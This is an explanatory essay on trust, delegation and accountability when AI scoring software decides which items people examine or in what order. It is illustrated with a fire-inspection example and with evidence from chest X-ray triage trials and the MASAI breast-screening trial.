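# Trust and accountability when AI systems choose what people examine first

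## What a person hands over when a machine chooses what they look at

Many organisations have more material than their staff can examine, and they use software to decide where staff should look. Hospitals use it to choose which scans to read first, law firms to find relevant documents in a lawsuit, welfare offices to select claims for inspection, employers to narrow down job applications, and armed forces to list possible targets. The software typically scores each item by how likely it is to contain what the organisation is looking for, such as signs of disease or a false statement. People then examine some or all of the items, starting with those that scored highest.

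In selection, software decides which items a person examines at all, or examines more closely. In prioritisation, the person will examine every item and the software decides only the order. Both differ from advice on an item the person is already looking at. For example, a fire department might be responsible for 10,000 buildings. If its inspectors will reach every building this year and software sets the order, the software is prioritising, and a mistaken score can leave a dangerous building waiting until December. If the inspectors have time for only 1,000 visits and the software chooses the buildings, it is selecting, and a dangerous building with a low score gets no visit. If an inspector is in a boiler room and a handheld device flags a valve as faulty, the device is giving advice. She may defer to it more than she should, but she can look at the valve herself.

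Whether a system selects or prioritises depends on staffing as much as on software. If inspectors cannot finish an ordered list within the year, the system is selecting what they inspect, even if the department calls it prioritisation. The cutoff depends on how many inspections they complete that year.

Under selection, the software can make two kinds of error, and inspections reveal only one. A false alarm is a sound building on the list. An inspector goes there, finds nothing, loses a morning and can report the mistake. A miss is a dangerous building left off the list. Nobody goes there, so nobody reports the mistake, and in the records the building looks like the thousands of sound ones around it. The department may discover the error some other way, most obviously through a fire, but by then the harm that inspections exist to prevent has happened. Under prioritisation, an inspector eventually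 visits the building, so the department discovers the error late, possibly after a fire.

### The arithmetic of a list

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 buildings have a serious fire hazard, and the 1,000 that the software selects include 90 of them. Three ratios describe the result.

- Recall is the share of all the items that matter which the system selects: 90 of 100, or 90%. Doctors call the same quantity sensitivity.
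- Precision is the share of the selected items that matter: 90 of 1,000, or 9%.
- Elusion is the share of the unselected items that did matter: 10 of 9,000, or about 0.11%.

With a precision of 9%, the list leads inspectors to a hazard nine times as often as visits chosen at random, which would find one only 1% of the time. The precision will still feel poor to the inspectors, because more than nine visits in ten turn up nothing.

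Elusion misleads in the other direction. If the department had chosen its 1,000 buildings at random, it would expect to catch 10 hazards and leave 90 among the remaining 9,000, for an elusion of 1%. Even without software, then, 99% of the skipped buildings would be safe. A system that missed half of the hazards would have an elusion of about 0.56%, and its vendor could truthfully advertise that more than 99% of the buildings it set aside were safe. When few items matter, a low elusion is easy to achieve and proves little unless someone also calculates the recall.

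From their 1,000 visits and the 90 hazards they found, the inspectors can calculate precision but not recall or elusion, which both depend on how many hazards are in the buildings that nobody visited. Suppose that the city has 300 hazardous buildings rather than 100, and that the software finds the same 90. Recall is then 30%, and elusion is 210 in 9,000, or 2.3%. The inspectors would make the same visits and write the same reports in either case, so they can't tell from their own work how many hazards were missed. To find out, somebody has to check some of the buildings that the software didn't select, as lawyers do when they read a random sample of the documents that their software set aside.

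The department can also raise or lower the threshold, the score above which a building gets a visit. In the table below, the row for 1,000 visits repeats the example, and the other rows are invented to go with it.

| Buildings selected | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | Recall | Precision | Elusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 75 | 25 | 75% | 15% | 0.26% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 9% | 0.11% |
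| 2,000 | 96 | 4 | 96% | 4.8% | 0.05% |
| 4,000 | 99 | 1 | 99% | 2.5% | 0.02% |

When visits increase from 500 to 1,000, it takes about 33 extra visits to find each extra hazard. From 1,000 to 2,000 it takes about 167, and from 2,000 to 4,000 about 667. Any score that ranks buildings well will show roughly this pattern, because it puts the likeliest buildings near the top and leaves the remaining hazards thinly spread below. Cormack and Grossman, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, describe the aim of software-assisted document searches as finding as much relevant information as possible "with reasonable effort". The traditional way to define that is to set a minimum acceptable recall, the share of relevant documents found. The visit figures don't determine how much effort is reasonable, so someone has to decide, for example, that finding one more hazard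 is worth 167 visits but not 667.

Whoever sets the threshold will hear more about the drawbacks of lowering it than about the benefits. When the department lowers it so that inspectors make 2,000 visits instead of 1,000, their success rate falls by almost half, and the software seems to them to have got worse. The extra visits reach six dangerous buildings that would otherwise have gone unvisited, but no inspector can tell which six those were. One would expect the inspectors' complaints to push the threshold back up.

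### Trust and reliance

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust precisely enough to apply to such a list. By this definition, a person trusts an AI system when she believes it can keep a particular contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. A contract is any specific behaviour she counts on, whether or not anyone has written it down. If she sees no risk of a bad outcome, she is not accepting any vulnerability, so she is not trusting the system.

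They want the contract made explicit, and selection shows why. The department depends on the buildings off the list being safe to leave or, where the software only sets the order, safe to delay. It is easy to confuse this with the claim that the buildings on the list are worth a visit, for which the inspectors have excellent evidence. Finding ninety hazards in 1,000 visits is hardly evidence that the other buildings are safe to leave or delay, as the city with 300 hazards shows.

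People can also trust a system for the wrong reasons. Jacovi and his co-authors call trust warranted when it is caused by the system's ability to keep the contract. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model's predictions because the interface looks polished. If the predictions got worse but the interface stayed the same, the user would trust the model just as much. They therefore propose measuring how much people trust a system, changing how good it is, and measuring again to see whether their trust changes.

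To apply this test to the fire department, suppose that a new kind of hazard, perhaps batteries stored in basements, spreads through the city and the score does not pick it up. Hazards rise from 100 to 300, and the software still finds 90. It no longer fulfils the contract that matters, but the inspectors trust it as much as before because nothing they can see has changed. They would notice some other failures. If the software began to pick at random, they would find about 10 hazards instead of 90 and would soon ask questions. Their trust therefore responds to part of what the system can do, but not to misses. In that respect, their trust was unwarranted even in the good year, when recall was 90% and trusting the list did little harm.

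Jacovi and colleagues name two sources of warranted trust. A person may understand how the system reasons and find that it reasons as she thinks it should, or she may have seen it pass an evaluation on cases like those it will be used on. For the fire department, a proper evaluation has to include buildings that the software would leave out. Self-explaining models appeal to people who want to understand the reasoning, because they explain each output as part of producing it. But the inspectors would ordinarily read those explanations only for the 1,000 buildings on their list.

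The definition is awkward to apply here because of who is vulnerable. In the paper's own example, a loan officer who uses a credit score risks a default, while the applicant risks losing a loan he deserves. The paper counts the applicant as trusting the model only if he has some choice about its use. Tenants in the 9,000 unselected buildings have no such choice and may never have heard of the software. They carry most of the danger without trusting it, so the department accepts vulnerability to the system largely on their behalf.

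Reliance differs from trust because it means acting on a system's output, whatever one believes about it. An inspector who thinks the list is rubbish but has orders to work through it relies on it completely. Philosophers often draw the distinction differently. According to *Contextual Trust* (Kearns 2022), an undergraduate thesis at Stanford, Annette Baier held that we can feel betrayed by those we trust but only disappointed by what we merely rely on. Kearns also observes that people who lack trust look for verification instead. An inspector could verify the list only by visiting the other buildings, which is the work the department adopted the software to avoid.

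People who are free to choose tend to rely on an AI system when they believe it is accurate. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants work with a simulated AI system on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, for 7,200 trials in all. On each trial, participants either accepted the system's output or acted independently, and their choice depended mainly on how accurate they believed the system to be. Feedback moved these beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A participant who rated the system 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, although its accuracy differed from task to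 task.

The experiment used scripted outputs in short sessions, and nobody in it was choosing what somebody else would look at. Its findings are still discouraging for inspectors, because participants were slow to correct their beliefs even as results came in. An inspector gets results on false alarms but none on misses, so she has no evidence for correcting her beliefs about misses. A good record on the selected buildings may well also raise her opinion of how the software handles the rest, though the experiment did not test this.

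### The decision to delegate

Somebody decided that the fire department would work this way. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) call this kind of choice a second-order decision. It sets a strategy in advance for avoiding first-order decisions, such as whether to inspect a particular building, or for making them easier. Such strategies include adopting a rule, flipping a coin and delegating to someone else. They argue that rational people try to minimise the total of the effort spent deciding and the harm done by errors, so it can make sense to accept some mistakes to avoid thinking about every case. One of their examples is a student who applies to only five graduate schools, knowing that a school she left out may be better than the best one that admits her.

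That example is close to selection, except that the student bears her own losses. When the chief adopts the software, her department saves time, but tenants bear the harm from the errors.

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) treat acting on an AI recommendation as delegation in Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's sense. On their account, asking how far to trust the system means asking whether the delegate deserves the job. They complain that researchers have asked this question about problems it does not suit, because it presupposes that someone can say what the correct output would have been. An expert who visits a building can usually say whether it has a fire hazard, but in other fields people disagree about which items matter. Where they disagree, even a full search of the unselected items would not settle the system's recall.

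Delegating to software also differs from delegating to a person. In Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's scheme, a person who delegates does little thinking beforehand and leaves it to a delegate, who thinks when the case arrives. With a scoring system, the developer (the organisation that builds it) works out the scoring in advance, the deployer (the organisation that puts it to use) sets or accepts a threshold, and the results are mechanical after that. This matches Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's description of a rule, and they note that rules typically cover some cases they should not and leave out some they should cover. The fire department feels that it has consulted an expert, but it has been given a rule. A human delegate might notice the smell of smoke in a building that the rule excludes.

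The fire department can easily understate how much it has delegated. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) asked people online how much AI involvement they wanted in 100 tasks. The four options were no AI, a human in the lead, an AI system in the lead, and full automation. Each of the survey's two versions collected about five answers per task, and no task averaged out at full automation. People mostly wanted the human to lead and the AI system to assist. The fire department could sincerely describe its software that way, because an inspector decides what to do about each building she visits. But the software's output is final for the other 9,000 buildings, so the process is fully automated for nine-tenths of the city.

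People can also delegate to avoid blame. Sunstein (2023), in a later chapter also called *Second-Order Decisions*, warns that delegation may be an abdication of responsibility, and describes legislators who pass a vague law knowing that the agency applying it will take the criticism. He also lists ways to keep control over a delegate, such as treating its output only as advice or keeping the power to end the arrangement. Both require the person who delegated to notice when things go wrong. Software also cannot answer its critics as an agency can.

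### One fire, four kinds of responsibility

Suppose one of the ten missed buildings, a block of flats with faulty wiring and a score just under the threshold, burns down. People will ask who was responsible, and they may mean different things by it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. For organisations, accountability, the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences, is the part of moral responsibility that most needs its own name.

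Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The wiring was a cause of the fire by this definition. If a visit would have got the wiring fixed, the low score and the choice to stop at 1,000 visits were causes too, so a piece of software can be one of a fire's many causes.

The fire chief is accountable to the city council, which can cut her budget or dismiss her and will want to know why the department skipped that block. It is true that the software scored the block low, but that does not explain why she let a score with that threshold decide. The software cannot answer to the council in her place. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but cannot have duties, liability or moral responsibility, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently.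 Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where harm occurs and no human seems to meet the conditions for being responsible either.

Liability may fall on the city, which employs the chief, and on the landlord. According to *What's my role?* (2024), it can involve paying compensation, obeying a legal order or suffering punishment. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) notes that the law sometimes makes a party liable regardless of moral fault, for instance for what its employees do. The sources differ on whether liability requires a causal contribution. Porter and colleagues treat one as necessary, while *What's my role?* allows that someone can be vicariously responsible without having contributed at all.

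The remaining question is about role, meaning whose job it was to find the wiring. The inspectors' job was to visit the buildings on the list, and they did. A written procedure might add that they must "oversee" the software, but Porter and colleagues propose that a role responsibility should be practically achievable with the support its holder has. An inspector who receives only the selected buildings cannot oversee what the software leaves out. The chief could have assigned someone to visit a sample of the other 9,000 buildings. If she did not, the role was unassigned, which is one of the failures of role responsibility that *What's my role?* mentions, and every inspector could do the job properly without anyone looking at that block.

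## Chest X-rays: changing the order in which scans are read

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, usually have a queue of scans to read, and at many hospitals they read them in order of arrival. The doctor who orders a scan can mark it as urgent, but these labels are often incomplete or ambiguous, as Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues note in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (2020).

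Worklist software checks each new scan for signs of dangerous conditions and moves suspicious scans up the queue. Baltruschat and colleagues tested a version that looked for eight findings on chest X-rays. Two radiologists had ranked the findings by urgency, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) first. An X-ray with a suspected pneumothorax therefore went ahead of one with suspected fluid around the lung, and both went ahead of an X-ray on which the software found nothing. A radiologist still reads every X-ray, so when the software misses a finding, the patient waits longer for that reading.

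### Who waits longer

Suppose twelve scans are waiting for one radiologist, who takes ten minutes over each. She opens the first at once and the last after 110 minutes. If the software flags the last scan and moves it to the front, that patient waits 110 minutes less and the other eleven each wait ten minutes more, so the total wait is unchanged. Reordering still helps, because a wait of nearly two hours matters far more to someone with a collapsed lung than to someone with healthy lungs. But the software has to flag scans sparingly, because flagging all twelve would leave the order unchanged.

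Suppose the first scan in line shows a collapsed lung and the software misses it. The patient is worse off than if the hospital had no software, because a radiologist reading in order of arrival would have opened the scan at once. Each flagged scan that goes ahead of the missed one adds ten minutes to its wait. If the software flags five of the scans behind it, the missed scan waits 50 minutes, and if three more flagged scans arrive during that time, it waits 80.

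A maximum waiting time limits this harm. Under a one-hour limit, any scan that has waited an hour goes to the front whether or not the software flagged it, so the radiologist opens the missed scan after 60 minutes instead of 80. But the limit can also delay flagged scans. The six other unflagged scans from the original twelve reach the hour at the same moment as the missed one, when two of the three new flagged scans are still unread. Those two must then wait behind seven scans, or 70 minutes of reading, even if they show collapsed lungs too. With a very short limit, nearly every scan would reach it, and the radiologist would be back to reading in order of arrival.

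### A simulated hospital

Baltruschat and colleagues measured these effects in a simulation of the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf. They took arrival and reporting times from 1,408 real examinations, and estimated how common each finding was from 600 X-rays that a radiologist had labelled. They then ran about a million simulated X-rays through the queue.

They tried two thresholds. The first limited false alarms to 5% for each finding, but the software missed 18% of collapsed lungs. The second limited misses to 5%, but the software raised a false alarm for collapsed lung on 20% of the X-rays that did not show one. The table gives the time from X-ray to report, in minutes.

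| Order of reading | Collapsed lung, average | Collapsed lung, longest | Normal X-ray, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 |
| Software, few false alarms | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 |
| Software, few misses | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 |
| Few false alarms, plus a maximum wait | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 |
| Perfect software | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 |

The software more than halved the average wait for patients with a collapsed lung, but the longest wait among them rose from 15 hours to almost 20. Reducing the number of cases the software missed did not shorten the longest wait, perhaps because each scan it still missed was now queued behind more false alarms. Limiting how long any scan could wait did shorten it, and added only three minutes to the average. The paper claims that this limit solves the problem of missed scans, which slightly overstates the result, because the longest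 wait was still an hour and a half longer than when scans were read in order of arrival.

The neural network in this simulation is old by now, but the last row shows that even perfect software would have cut only another five minutes from the average. It would mainly have helped the patients whom the real software missed.

All of these savings require a queue. If only one scan is ahead of an urgent one, the software can save at most the time it takes to read that scan. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) analyzes this with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, treating radiologists as servers and images as customers.

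Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, checked a model of this kind against records from the University of Chicago, where radiologists had begun using software that flags clots in the arteries of the lung. During working hours, the average time to a report on a scan with a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. On nights, weekends and holidays, when new scans arrived less often, it fell only from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model had predicted reductions of about 30 minutes during working hours and 2 minutes at other times.

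The match is encouraging, but the study compares an earlier period with a later one, and the researchers had to discard 5,327 of 16,579 scans because the records showed the report finished before the scan. Thompson and colleagues also list earlier studies with conflicting results. Several found no significant time saving, while in another the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148. That study looked at clots found by chance on scans ordered for other reasons, which had presumably been waiting in a very slow queue.

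### The LungIMPACT trial

A faster report is useful if it leads to earlier care for the patient. The largest randomised test of this is LungIMPACT, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports results from five NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in England.

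The trial covered adults whose family doctor had sent them for a chest X-ray. qXR, software from the Indian company Qure.ai, analysed every X-ray for 29 kinds of abnormality, and whoever wrote the report could see its output. Separately for each site, the researchers randomly chose days on which the software also sent an alert to the worklist as soon as it suspected an abnormality, so that staff could report that X-ray immediately. On the other days, X-rays waited their usual turn. Because readers could see the software's output on all days, the trial tests the effect of changing the order but does not show whether readers do better with the software than without it.

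Between July 2023 and December 2024 the hospitals took 97,731 eligible X-rays, and the researchers analysed 93,326 of them. They had planned for eight trusts and 150,000 X-rays, according to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023). The trial still included 558 patients with lung cancer, 269 from days with prioritisation and 289 from days without. Both groups were slightly larger than the 265 patients the researchers had calculated they would need in each to detect a ten-day difference in time to diagnosis.

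| Median time from X-ray to | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, counting only those within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

CT, which builds a detailed cross-section of the body from many X-ray images, is the usual next test after a suspicious chest X-ray. The median time to CT was 53 days, longer than the 44 days to diagnosis, because many patients had CTs later for unrelated reasons. When Woznitza and colleagues counted only the CTs within 14 days, which were more likely to result from the X-ray, they again found no difference. They also found no difference in how advanced the cancers were at diagnosis, which left the time to the report as the only significant change.

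Part of the 13-hour gap may not be a gain, because prioritisation may have made some patients in the comparison group wait longer than they would have in an ordinary week. With a backlog of about two days, X-rays from days without prioritisation were presumably still in the queue when flagged X-rays from the next day overtook them.

Thirteen hours is about 1% of 46 days. Even if patients had received their diagnosis the full 13 hours sooner, a trial designed to detect a ten-day difference could not have detected it. The results for time to diagnosis are compatible with anything from a 17% reduction to a 16% increase, so they don't rule out a benefit of a week. But it's hard to see how prioritisation could have saved a week, since it only affected the wait for the report.

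The steps after the report took much longer. NHS guidance asks for a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. Across the whole trial, hospitals did 477 CTs within 72 hours and 172 on the same day, split almost evenly between the two groups. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said in *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, a statement from his hospital trust, UCLH, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". He meant the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the meeting of specialists.

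An earlier trial by some of the same researchers suggests that he is right. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022) had radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays, report them on the spot and send suspicious cases for a same-day CT. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It changed both when the X-ray was reported and what happened to the patient afterwards.

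AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported interim results from halfway through the LungIMPACT trial, when the time to CT was 27 days with prioritisation and 32 without, a statistically significant difference. That difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. A hospital that bought the software because of the interim results would have paid for a benefit that the full data do not show.

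The software and the radiology report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3%. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and recommended some action in 4,994, about 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which equals 4,994 plus the 1,756 disagreements nobody reviewed.) The experts suspected lung cancer in 672 cases, and 232 of those patients turned out to have it. Most of the disagreements were false alarms by the experts' standard. Among the disputed X-rays, they rejected 5,783 of the software's flags for a nodule, a small round spot that can be an early tumour, and accepted 1,306. Staff said they could dismiss most false alarms quickly.

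The software marked the X-rays of 503 of the 558 patients with cancer as abnormal, so poor detection does not explain why prioritisation failed to help. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals using AI on chest X-rays requested by family doctors should not include worklist prioritisation. They suggest that a flag should instead trigger an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, follow-up tests.

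### Brain haemorrhage and stroke

Triage software has more impressive results in emergencies, partly because minutes matter more there and partly because the studies are weaker. *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the first deployments, at Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system. For about three months in 2017, software checked 347 routine head CTs for bleeding and upgraded 94 to urgent. Radiologists interpreted the upgraded scans after a median of 19 minutes and the rest after a median of 512.

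The paper presents this as a 96% reduction in time to diagnosis, but that figure compares scans that the software moved forward with scans that it left alone. Geisinger could have produced much the same gap by marking 94 randomly chosen scans as urgent. The software's accuracy is more informative. Of the 94 scans, 60 did show a haemorrhage, and the software caught 70% of the haemorrhages among the routine scans. That implies it missed about 26, which stayed in the slow queue.

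Only five of the haemorrhages were new discoveries in outpatients. One was in an 88-year-old woman on blood thinners whose doctor had ordered a routine scan for confusion. A radiologist read the scan within 39 minutes, and doctors reversed the blood thinner before the bleed could grow. For her, a faster report meant faster treatment, because treatment could start as soon as someone knew about the bleed.

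In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, Ginat (2021) compared flagged and unflagged scans among 8,723 head scans. Viewing time did not differ significantly for emergency cases, probably because radiologists open those quickly anyway.

The evidence is better for strokes in which a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can remove the clot through a catheter, but the treatment works less well when it is delayed. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, studied four Houston hospitals that switched on alert software one after another, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. Among 243 patients who had a clot removed, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes, from a baseline of about 100.

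Staggering the start dates guards against a weakness of simple before-and-after studies. Hospitals are always trying to shorten this delay because their certification as stroke centres depends on it, so later patients may be treated faster regardless of the software. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), for example, is a before-and-after study of the same company's software at a single centre, and one of its authors works for that company.

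The Houston result does not isolate the effect of the alert, because the software also gave the whole stroke team the images and a group chat on their phones. Better coordination may account for much of the time saved. The researchers found no difference in disability after 90 days, though they had too few patients to expect one. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, which they could not readily explain. They also counted only patients who had the procedure, so the figures leave out anyone whose blockage both the software and staff missed.

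Still, the contrast with LungIMPACT makes sense. Eleven minutes is about a tenth of the time from arrival to clot removal, and a stroke team is ready to act on the alert. Someone with a suspicious chest X-ray has weeks of appointments ahead, even if the report arrives quickly.

### What the US rules expect of the reader

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a separate category for triage and notification software, and authorised the first such product, for suspected strokes, in 2018. Under the regulation, as reproduced on FindLaw, these devices notify clinicians that a time-sensitive image is available. They do not mark any location on the image or remove cases from the reading queue, and they run in parallel with the standard of care, "which remains the default option for all cases".

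The rule in the Federal Register (2020) puts these devices in Class II and requires developers to describe their algorithms and any limitations and to test performance under a protocol fixed in advance. The FDA's product description limits what the device can pass on from its image analysis to triage and notification. The setup in LungIMPACT would not fit this category, because qXR also marked suspicious areas for the reader.

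Under this category, a qualified person is supposed to read every scan as carefully as they would without the software, whatever it flags or misses. Thompson and colleagues similarly assume in their model that AI does not affect how radiologists read.

Keeping every scan in the queue does not protect a patient from delay if the software misses their condition. According to an FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics, one product that flags chest X-rays for suspected collapsed lung or fluid around the lung "does not alter the order" of the queue. But the flags are meant to get radiologists to open those X-rays first. When they do, an unflagged scan waits just as long as if the software had moved it back.

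A radiologist who sees flags on some scans also learns which scans have none. Woznitza and colleagues worry that frequent flags could make readers less alert to abnormalities on X-rays the software labels normal, or that false alarms could make them ignore the software altogether.

Staff at the LungIMPACT hospitals did not sound ready to defer to the software. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them for *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*. They mostly saw the software as a second pair of eyes and were unsure who would be liable for its mistakes. One radiologist complained that it ignored the patient's age and history and was "just saying there's a blob there". However, what staff say in interviews is weak evidence of how they read X-rays after seeing dozens of normal ones in an afternoon.

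### Trusting the software with a delay

If readers read every scan with full care, the hospital has to trust the software with very little. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, the contract is that an unflagged scan can safely wait as long as the new order makes it wait. By setting a maximum waiting time, a department can decide for itself how long that may be. If it would accept a four-hour wait for any chest X-ray, it can set the limit at four hours, but it then needs enough radiologists to meet that limit.

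Unlike the fire department, the hospital can also check whether its trust in the software is warranted. Someone reads the unflagged scans too, so the hospital can estimate the software's recall by comparing its flags with the readers' reports. The estimate depends on the readers' accuracy, because the comparison cannot reveal a cancer that both the software and the reader miss. In LungIMPACT, 33 of the 558 patients with cancer had X-rays that both had classified as normal, and their median time to diagnosis was 177 days.

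For another 53 patients, the software marked the X-ray as abnormal but the reader reported nothing abnormal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays both had marked as abnormal. Woznitza and colleagues so far know of only a few definite reader errors among such cases, and the software may have flagged something other than the cancer in some of them. But the readers could already see the software's output, so reading these X-rays earlier in the day would not have helped.

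By contrast, the software classified 22 patients' X-rays as normal when the reader did not. These patients had a diagnosis after a median of 50 days because someone had examined their X-rays carefully.

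## Breast screening: deciding which scans get a second reader

Screening programmes invite healthy women for regular mammograms, X-rays of the breast, to find cancers before they cause symptoms. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, because the second sometimes catches what the first overlooks. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Double reading also requires twice as many readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

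In LungIMPACT, software changed when a radiologist read a scan, whereas in breast screening, researchers have tested software that changes how many radiologists read it. If the software gives a scan a low score, one radiologist reads it instead of the usual two.

### How the Swedish trial assigned readers

The largest test is a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Women at four screening sites had their mammograms as usual, and a computer then randomly assigned each examination to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without software. In the other group, Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, first scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10.

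The software also helped radiologists read the scans. They could see every scan's score, and the software marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more. Radiologists read these scans first without the marks and then with them. The researchers told them to call women back for further tests if their scans were among the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Lång and colleagues broke down the first 39,996 women in the software group by score. The software failed to process the scans of 306 of these women, so they got no score and their scans went through the standard procedure.

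| Score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The 7% of scans that scored 10 contained 85% of the cancers found at screening. Recall for all cancers could be lower, because the 85% leaves out cancers that screening missed. If a scan scored 4 and its only reader missed a cancer, that cancer would not be counted.

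### Counting the cancers that screening missed

Some cancers missed at screening are found later. A woman whose mammogram was read as normal may find a lump eight months afterwards, and her diagnosis goes into a cancer registry. Doctors call a cancer that appears before the next screening an interval cancer. The MASAI researchers also counted cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Checking later diagnoses let them learn about misses without relying on the software or the radiologists.

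*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes interval cancers as more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening, and calls their rate a key measure of a programme's quality.

Some interval cancers are reading errors, but others grow quickly after a normal mammogram or are invisible in dense tissue. According to Lång and colleagues, about 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs when someone reviews the earlier image. Randomisation should make fast-growing tumours equally common in both groups, so a large difference in interval cancers between the groups would have to come from the reading. Counting interval cancers still leaves out slow-growing cancers that a reader missed and the next screening caught.

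The researchers decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for fewer readings. This limit is called a non-inferiority margin, and the trial had to rule out a larger increase to pass. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened.

Because interval cancers are rare, the trial needed about 100,000 women. A single clinic would struggle to repeat the check quickly. A clinic that screened 10,000 women would expect around 18 interval cancers and could not tell a 20% increase from chance.

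### What MASAI found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the main result. The researchers randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and excluded 19 from the analysis. An earlier paper, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), reported the cancers found at screening and the number of readings.

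| | With software | Two readers, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with software, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper limit was just within the trial's 20% margin, so the trial passed, but it did not show that software reduces interval cancers. The press text in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says that software reduces them by 12%. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly describes the reduction as not significant.

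The evidence that radiologists found more cancers at screening is much stronger. They found 29% more per 1,000 women, with 44% fewer readings. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups, so radiologists found the extra cancers without raising many more false alarms.

The researchers calculated sensitivity, the medical term for recall, by dividing the cancers found at screening by all the cancers known after follow-up. This gives 338 out of 420 with software and 262 out of 355 without. Chance may explain some of the 65 extra cancers in the software group. Otherwise, women in the control group probably had similar tumours that nobody had discovered by the end of the follow-up. If so, the true sensitivity of double reading was below 73.8%.

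Finding those tumours early helps a woman only if they would eventually have harmed her. Some of the additional cancers were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some in situ cancers never become dangerous. Hernström and colleagues counted 68 in situ cancers with software and 45 without. About half of the increase was high-grade disease, which is more likely to progress, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. They also counted 270 invasive cancers with software and 217 without, so harmless disease is unlikely to account for most of the gain. Later screening rounds should show whether the control group had cancers that this one missed.

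### A different version or a different clinic

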